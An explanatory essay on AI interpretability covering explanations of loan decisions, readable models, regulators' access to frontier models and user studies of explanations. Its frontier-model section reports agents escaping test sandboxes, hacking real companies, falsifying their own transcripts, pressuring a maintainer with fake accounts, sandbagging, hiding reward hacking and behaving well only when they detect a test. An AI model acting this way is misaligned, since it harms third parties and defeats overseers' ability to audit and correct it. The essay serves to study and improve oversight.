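Calculating Shapley values or searching for counterfactuals only requires running the model on altered inputs, so someone could do both through an online service without seeing the weights. If a programmer replaced the loan network with three ordinary formulas that always gave the same scores, every Shapley value and counterfactual would stay the same. Neither method would identify the network's second unit, although switching it off turns the first applicant's refusal into an approval.

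This matters little to most applicants, who can change their debt but not a hidden unit. It might matter more to a regulator. Suppose a larger network estimated applicants' ages from their residence and other details, and used that estimate to refuse older people. Shapley values for the inputs would divide the effect among those details, so none of the reasons given would be "age". A regulator could discover the problem by finding a feature for age inside the network and testing how the decisions change when that feature is removed.

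Both methods are also harder to apply when a language model reads a whole application letter, because the input is thousands of tokens long and changing a single token rarely corresponds to a reason a person would recognise. Asking the model for its reasons is risky too. Young's experiments showed that models' explanations often omit a hint that changed the answer, so a lender that copied the model's explanation into a notice without checking it might leave out a principal reason.

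### Should lenders use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the person receiving it can't tell whether it is wrong in their case. Rudin therefore wants people to make high-stakes decisions with models that are understandable from the start.

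Rudin disputes the common assumption that this would make decisions less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as income or age and have been well prepared, Rudin writes, complex methods often do no better than simple ones. For example, US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin and colleagues found that a short list of rules was about as accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

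In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain models that predict whether people will repay loans secured on their homes. Rudin's team submitted a model that was readable by design and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried. It resembled a small neural network, but each hidden unit combined related factors into a score with a clear meaning. This design avoids units like the second one in the loan network, which mixes debt, years and income.

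Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that if many different models fit a set of data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible when the data are noisy, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular task has such a model.

The COMPAS result may reflect the difficulty of predicting crime more than a general fact about models. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS. When even the best predictions are this poor, the data may contain few patterns that only a complex model could use. In lending, small differences in accuracy can matter. A readable model with an error rate half a percentage point higher would make 5,000 extra mistakes in a million decisions. Whether a readable model is less accurate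 at all has to be tested on each lender's data.

An explanation of one decision can be accurate while leaving out most of the model. "You would have been approved with a debt of 1.8" is exactly true of the loan network, and anyone with access to the network can confirm it. The claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore too broad, though it is a good objection to a simple model that imitates a complex one, like the lender's one-line summary that failed for all 50 long-term residents.

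Readable models are hardest to build for images and language. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. No comparable model exists for general-purpose language. Korznikov and colleagues built a sparse transformer that is a step toward one, but it handles only children's stories and needs far more neurons than an ordinary model.

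A readable model can still contain a bad rule, such as the loan network's penalty for long stays, but a reviewer can see the rule before the lender refuses anyone. Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more skill and computation to build, and that companies have little reason to make the effort when they can make money by keeping a model secret.

Rudin suggests a rule that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A lender would then have to show how much accuracy it gains from its complex model, which neither Regulation B nor the GDPR ruling requires.

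## What can regulators learn from inside a frontier model?

A lender owes a refused applicant the reasons for one decision. Regulators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, also have to consider harm to people who made no application, such as those whose computers a model breaks into. They may want to know why an incident happened, whether a model has a dangerous tendency, or whether it will never do a certain thing, and each question needs different evidence.

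| Question | Internal evidence needed | What testing from outside can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Did a known flaw cause this incident? | A record of the run, the same weights, and a change to the suspected cause that makes the behaviour disappear | Reruns with a different prompt |
| Does the model have a dangerous tendency? | A mechanism that drives the behaviour in many situations, including ones the model treats as real | Examples of the behaviour |
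| Can a harmful behaviour be ruled out? | An account of everything that could produce it, on any input | A limit on how often it occurs in situations like the tests |

For the loan network, anyone can answer the last question with certainty, because its formulas prove that it never approves an applicant whose debt equals or exceeds their income. Nobody can write such formulas for a frontier model. If a behaviour never appears in 3,000 random tests, its true rate in similar situations is probably below 1 in 1,000, but it could still appear hundreds of times in a million similar uses. This estimate also doesn't apply if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

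### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The agents had researched how to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. It couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing falsifications.

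METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Investigators therefore couldn't test an explanation by changing something inside the model and running it again. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. He thinks this was partly because the tools for studying such long episodes are still immature.

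Sometimes a flaw outside the model explains part of an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The error explains how Claude reached those systems, but not whether it still believed they were simulated when it broke in. If it no longer believed that, fixing the configuration would leave a more serious problem unsolved.

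Even finding the incidents was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Its staff found the fourth after they noticed that some transcripts were missing while preparing material for METR. They then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

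One possible explanation was that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. AISI tested this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate didn't fall. This is useful evidence that AISI could get without the weights, but a model may not believe what it is told. A stronger test would find the model's internal representation of being tested, suppress it, and replay the scenario.

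The same test could help explain why newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the improvement might disappear in real use.

### Searching for a planted tendency

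To test whether an audit can uncover a hidden tendency, researchers need a model whose tendency they already know. They usually plant the tendency through training, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it.

In 2025, Anthropic gave four human teams the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and to hide this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that several teams had found the problem and that some had used interpretability tools productively. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a public version of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others could test auditing methods on it.

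A team's success with many tools doesn't show which ones it needed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically in *AuditBench*. They made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too readily to the user. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools.

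Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only needed to send prompts to the model and read its answers. The most effective ones used other language models to write many varied prompts. Some tools revealed useful evidence when researchers tested them separately but didn't improve the agent's investigations. An agent, like a human inspector, has to recognise which of a tool's many outputs matter. The results may therefore depend as much on the agent's skill as on the tools, and a better investigator might gain more from examining the model's internals.

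Some models might hide an ability instead of a preference. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and it matters to a regulator whose rules depend on what a model can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify the underperforming ones.

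Testing from outside failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations, were more promising, but behaviours that the first team had trained into the models made the probes' results misleading. Training the sandbagging models further, on a single correct demonstration, did get them to perform at full strength. Some of the honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator could still use this method to measure what a model can do, even if it couldn't tell whether the model had been hiding anything. The regulator would need to be able to train the model but wouldn't need to understand how it works.

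Planted tendencies also differ from ones that arise by accident. In 2026, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used them in another blind audit. It didn't train them to hide the sabotage or evade the audit. Catching all three would therefore show that auditors can find a model that sabotages openly, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can find one that tries to avoid detection.

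These experiments are still the best way to decide how much a clean audit is worth. If p is the chance beforehand that a model has a dangerous tendency, and s is the share of such models that the audit catches, then

chance after a clean audit = p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ps)

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before an audit. If the audit catches 80 percent of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If it catches only 20 percent, the chance is still about 8 percent. Researchers can use auditing games to estimate the catch rate for tendencies they thought to plant, but the rate may be much lower for others.

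### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish most of their internal evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. One of the clearest examples concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, however, and behaved well when it did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the 2025 essay by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic's researchers responded. They found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, called a steering vector, and subtracted it while the model ran:

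new activation = old activation − strength × steering vector

With the vector subtracted, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8 percent, which was enough to show that the original result couldn't be trusted. Outside testing alone would have supported a much more reassuring conclusion. The 8 percent isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the method only partly suppressed the awareness and may also have changed other things.

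Internal evidence has also been useful in later cards. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview estimated that in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model considered whether it was being tested but did not write this down. A monitor that read only the model's text would have missed those cases.

The same model sometimes behaved recklessly during ordinary work. For example, it searched other programs' memory for passwords, and it once shut down every user's evaluations when asked to stop one. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the card, features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. These features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, according to a companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*. Anthropic went further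 in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, writing that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

That conclusion would matter to a regulator, since a model that misunderstands a rule needs a different remedy from one that knowingly breaks it. But a feature's label is weak evidence of intent. A feature that researchers labelled "concealment" might respond to any text about hiding something, including when the model is trying not to hide anything. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the model still takes the action would give better evidence, especially alongside the faithfulness tests that Barez and colleagues recommend. A regulator also sees only the episodes and features that the company chose to publish.

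### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the broader question of how likely misaligned models are to cause a catastrophe. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic supports the second of these with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

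Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from its previous estimate of "very low". Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The incidents raised the estimate even though the company's earlier assessments had included internal evidence.

METR's reviewers agreed with the conclusion, but mostly for a different reason. In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods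 would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for the agreement matters because limited capability is a temporary safeguard. Each new model can weaken it, and if Anthropic's methods wouldn't detect a higher risk, nobody can count on being warned.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't examine the models' activations themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

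Giving reviewers more access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers saw much more of the company's evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Even the reviewers found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

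Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. An AI auditor has to rely heavily on judgement because there are no established rules to check against, as there are for financial accounts. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other people can disagree with that judgement.

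### Should auditors get the weights?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case for giving auditors deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also use the model's weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how the output would respond to small changes inside the model. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

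White-box access lets auditors search for harmful inputs much more efficiently, because they can use gradients to find changes to an input that make a bad output more likely. Auditors can also train the model further to reveal abilities it normally doesn't show, as Taylor and colleagues did with the sandbagging models. Interpretability is only one reason for white-box access, so the case for access doesn't depend on anyone being able to understand the whole network.

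The main objection to giving auditors access to weights is that they are valuable and dangerous to leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take a copy. A company could let them run experiments through a restricted interface or on its own computers at a secure site. These arrangements protect the weights but give the company some control over which experiments are possible, so an authority would need the power to require the ones it wants.

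EU law comes closest to giving an authority that power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents aren't enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover experiments on them. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

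California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law gives state officials a general right to run experiments on a model's weights. An official who doubted a statement such as "the model knew this was wrong" would have to ask the company for more evidence.

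Federal proposals would go further, but none was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would be in the best position to examine activations or reproduce an incident, provided the final law let them choose their own experiments and required companies to keep the models involved in incidents.

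### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about what such inspectors should hope to find. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compared the goal to a medical scan that could reveal whether a model tends to lie, seek power or resist its safeguards. He wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but he feared that very powerful systems might arrive first. He argued that governments should encourage companies to be open about their methods and should buy time for the research, because otherwise we would deploy systems central to the economy and national security without knowing how they work.

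Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue the opposite in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare a large model to complex systems such as the weather or a brain, and share Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that anyone could compress such a model into a readable account. They also point to a decade of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. They prefer to work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and learning to detect and control those patterns without explaining every part of the model.

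The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott's approach also needs access to activations. The steering vector that exposed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests is the kind of tool they favour, and researchers did not have to trace a circuit to find it. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better in this case than more complex ones.

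By then, Nanda's team had turned from complete reverse engineering to specific safety problems, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 making them more accurate with fewer active features, but it didn't know how accurate they needed to be to be useful. In its tests, classifiers built from these features mostly didn't cope better with unfamiliar data. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees some people want.

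Critics think the practical approach may discard too much. One commenter on the team's essay pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their discoveries would be used. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparing internal methods with outside ones that take fewer resources on a single measure favours whichever method scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. Monitors pose this danger for regulators. A monitor that detects known kinds of deception may work for reasons nobody has checked, and then fail on a new kind.

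In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted from fully understanding models towards practical work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and finding the causes of incidents. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

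## Do explanations help people judge a system?

Regulators can hire specialists to examine a model's activations, but most other people have to judge an AI system from its answers and any explanation that comes with them. To test whether an explanation helps the public understand a system, researchers need a task that people can pass or fail. They have mostly asked people to predict what a system will do, notice when it is wrong, or decide when to rely on it. Someone who is refused a loan has a different task, contesting the decision.

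Someone can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A person who has memorised the loan network's formulas can predict every refusal but can't tell which of the refused applicants would have repaid. An applicant who sees that the lender recorded the wrong debt can contest the refusal even if they can't predict any other decision. Someone who knows that a system is right 99 percent of the time has good reason to rely on it, even with no idea how it works.

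### Guessing apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested several of these abilities together in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple model.

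Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and nearly the same predictions. Only how the model was presented differed. Some people got a model that used two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one that used all eight. Some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, the people with a model guessed its prediction for each of twelve new ones, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overvalued it because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without adjusting for how unusual they were in a one-bedroom apartment.

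| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | People who saw the weights of the two-input model did best |
| Follow the model on ordinary apartments | They followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its weights |
| Correct the model on the three-bathroom apartment | People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't |

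On ordinary apartments, having any model helped, and people would have done better still by copying its predictions exactly.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the weights made them worse at this again. The effect essentially disappeared when a red message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

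Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the strange layout. The warning's success fits this explanation, although the experiments didn't measure attention directly. The harm therefore seems to depend on how and when people see the weights. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the weights and working out where the model would fail, so the same information that made lay people less likely to correct a flaw helped specialists find it.

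### Predicting a classifier, and misreading a chart

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. They collected more than 2,100 responses from 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. The students studied examples of the classifier's decisions and predicted its decisions on new inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and made more predictions. In another version of the test, they predicted how the classifier would respond to an edited input.

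The study tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and on records of people's incomes. Only two gave clear improvements. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised students' accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 percent. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points, from 63 percent. Each result has a margin of error of about 9 points. The study made 20 such comparisons, so about one would pass the usual significance test by chance even if no explanation worked. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped. They rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it didn't clearly help.

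Data scientists also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 of them use one of two standard tools on a dataset with six planted problems. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a model that adds up a separate effect for each input. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made 38-year-olds look unusually likely to earn a lot. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. Another wrote that the reason was unclear but that the chart "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

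### Explanations written by language models

Those studies used small models whose explanations were weights, charts or examples. A chatbot usually explains its answer with a fluent argument, which may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers.

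*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people judging answers they mostly couldn't check. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25, and the questions came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

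| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, the two-sided arguments and, to a lesser extent, the summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is stronger than these results support. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so the 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The two-sided arguments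 are promising but need a larger trial.

An explanation can improve people's results without improving their judgement. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations make people follow 5 percent more of its advice, whether right or wrong. They gain four correct decisions and lose one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a pattern like this. With explanations, people correctly followed or overrode the advice more often, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

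### Loans and medical advice

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide whether to approve eight loan applications. They worked without AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Neither lists of each input's importance nor counterfactuals improved accuracy significantly, though both came close to the strict threshold the researchers had set. In a later exploratory analysis, counterfactuals did improve accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand than the lists. The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect on behaviour, with high confidence more than tripling the odds that people would agree with the AI.

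*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions and could revise their answers after seeing the assistant's answers and sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

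The physicians also judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer. When the assistant was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer in 77 percent of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34 percent if they didn't. When the assistant was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the assistant's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the support at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A plausible wrong answer may be easier to find sources for and also more persuasive on its own. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations, so the overall gain may have come from the answers alone.

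People can also trust a system too little. On the same two measures, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists resisted wrong advice in 86 percent of cases but took right advice in only 10 percent of the cases where it would have corrected them. A more persuasive explanation might have helped those doctors.

### Feeling that one understands

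People tend to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people felt they knew how things like zips and bicycles worked until they had to explain them in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a later experiment by Chromik and colleagues that found the same illusion with AI. After reading explanations of a system, people felt they understood it but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), people's opinion of their own understanding consistently fell when they had to apply it.

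An explanation spares readers the work that would show them what they have misunderstood. For example, a long-term resident may read "length of residence" in a refusal notice and wrongly conclude that their stay was too short. They won't discover the mistake unless somebody asks them to predict how the system would decide a case.

False explanations can also make people feel that they understand a system. In Palod and colleagues' study, a different model wrote one-sided arguments after seeing DeepSeek R1's answer, so the arguments couldn't be a record of how R1 had reached it. Participants still rated 83 percent of them as helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for R1's own written reasoning.

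Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names in the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the other group, so what the charts showed made some difference. But they found the explanations just as reasonable and considered the model just as ready for use.

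People may also judge the reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the verdict. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), users of a claim-checking system rated some explanations as more useful than no explanation, but the explanations had no measurable effect on their confidence or trust.

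### Explanations that helped

Some explanations improve people's decisions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a study in which 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation would give reasons for the AI's choice, pilates. In the contrastive one, people read that resistance training, which many people would choose, builds muscle better than pilates but does less for flexibility. People who saw contrastive explanations later made better choices on their own than people who saw ordinary ones. This shows that they learned about exercise, but not that they learned how the AI worked or when it would fail.

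*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that linked each claim about a dataset to the steps and results behind it. People who saw these links tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. Program code was less helpful than the links for spotting incorrect claims, presumably because it was harder to read. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises experiments by Chen and colleagues in which showing people similar examples improved their overall performance, but highlighting the important inputs didn't.

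These explanations all gave people something to compare with the answer, such as a rival choice, a result or a similar case. Kim and colleagues' sources did too, as did the accidental contradictions in some of Theta's explanations, which made people less likely to accept wrong answers. A one-sided argument offers no such comparison. But people also have to make the comparison correctly. The physicians who found support for a wrong diagnosis were misled even though they had looked at the sources.

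The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) found mixed results on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. Making people decide before they see the AI's advice reduces their reliance on wrong advice, but they tend to dislike this approach, which makes it hard to get them to adopt it.

### Nobody has tested circuits on the public

No published study seems to have tested what non-specialists learn from circuits, features or attribution graphs. Recent work such as *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates graph labelling to save researchers time. The closest evidence comes from *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), in which people saw the architecture of a much simpler model. They found it both hard to understand and not detailed enough.

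A graph that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin is far easier to read than that. But the experiments above give no reason to assume that people who find it clear could use it. A fair test would have participants predict what the model would answer if researchers replaced Texas with California, and then try to tell a graph behind a right answer from one behind a wrong answer. Some participants would have to see false graphs, so that researchers could check whether people did any better with real ones.

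### Should the public rely on experts and tests?

People take medicines without knowing how they work, because a regulator has checked trials showing that the medicines are effective. Perhaps AI systems should earn trust in the same way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues for checking systems' performance instead of explaining their decisions. It cites a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations, which failed to reveal the bias. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Ghassemi and colleagues likewise argue that explanations of individual decisions shouldn't replace rigorous validation. The same paper describes experiments on skin disease in which lay people deferred more than experienced physicians did to an AI that explained its advice.

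This is a strong argument about when to rely on a system. A careful trial can measure how often a model is wrong, and for whom, which no lay person could work out from a paragraph of reasons. But the intermediaries have to run those trials, because experts who only look at explanations can be misled too, as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were.

Lending decisions are also harder to test than drugs. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, but a lender usually doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

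Even a thoroughly tested model that works as designed can make the wrong decision about someone if their data is wrong, and no test of the model would reveal the error. Suppose the first applicant's debt was really 1.5 but a credit bureau reported it as 2. With the correct figure, the loan network gives a score of 1 and approves the loan. Knowing the model's average accuracy wouldn't help the applicant find the error. Being told "You would have been approved with a debt of 1.8" would help, because they know their debt was lower than that. They don't need to understand the network to notice the mistake.

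A reason like this is still easy to misread. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes how refused applicants tend to draw wider conclusions from a counterfactual, such as that similar applicants should make similar changes. These conclusions may be false for a complex model. In the loan network, less debt always helps, so a debt of 1.7 would also have been enough. Another model might approve an applicant with a debt of 1.8 but refuse the same applicant with a debt of 1.7.

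A single counterfactual also won't always contain what the applicant needs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that people should be able to request several and choose what to ask about, partly so that a lender can't pick the explanation that suits it. It also concedes that many people won't know which questions to ask. None of the experiments described here tested whether explanations helped people contest decisions about themselves, so they don't show how often this would work.

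Intermediaries could help with this as well as with testing. An adviser with access to the lender's model could try different values for a refused applicant and check the recorded data against the applicant's documents. An adviser who had seen other refusals might start by asking what would have happened with fewer years at the same address, which a long-term resident might never think to ask.
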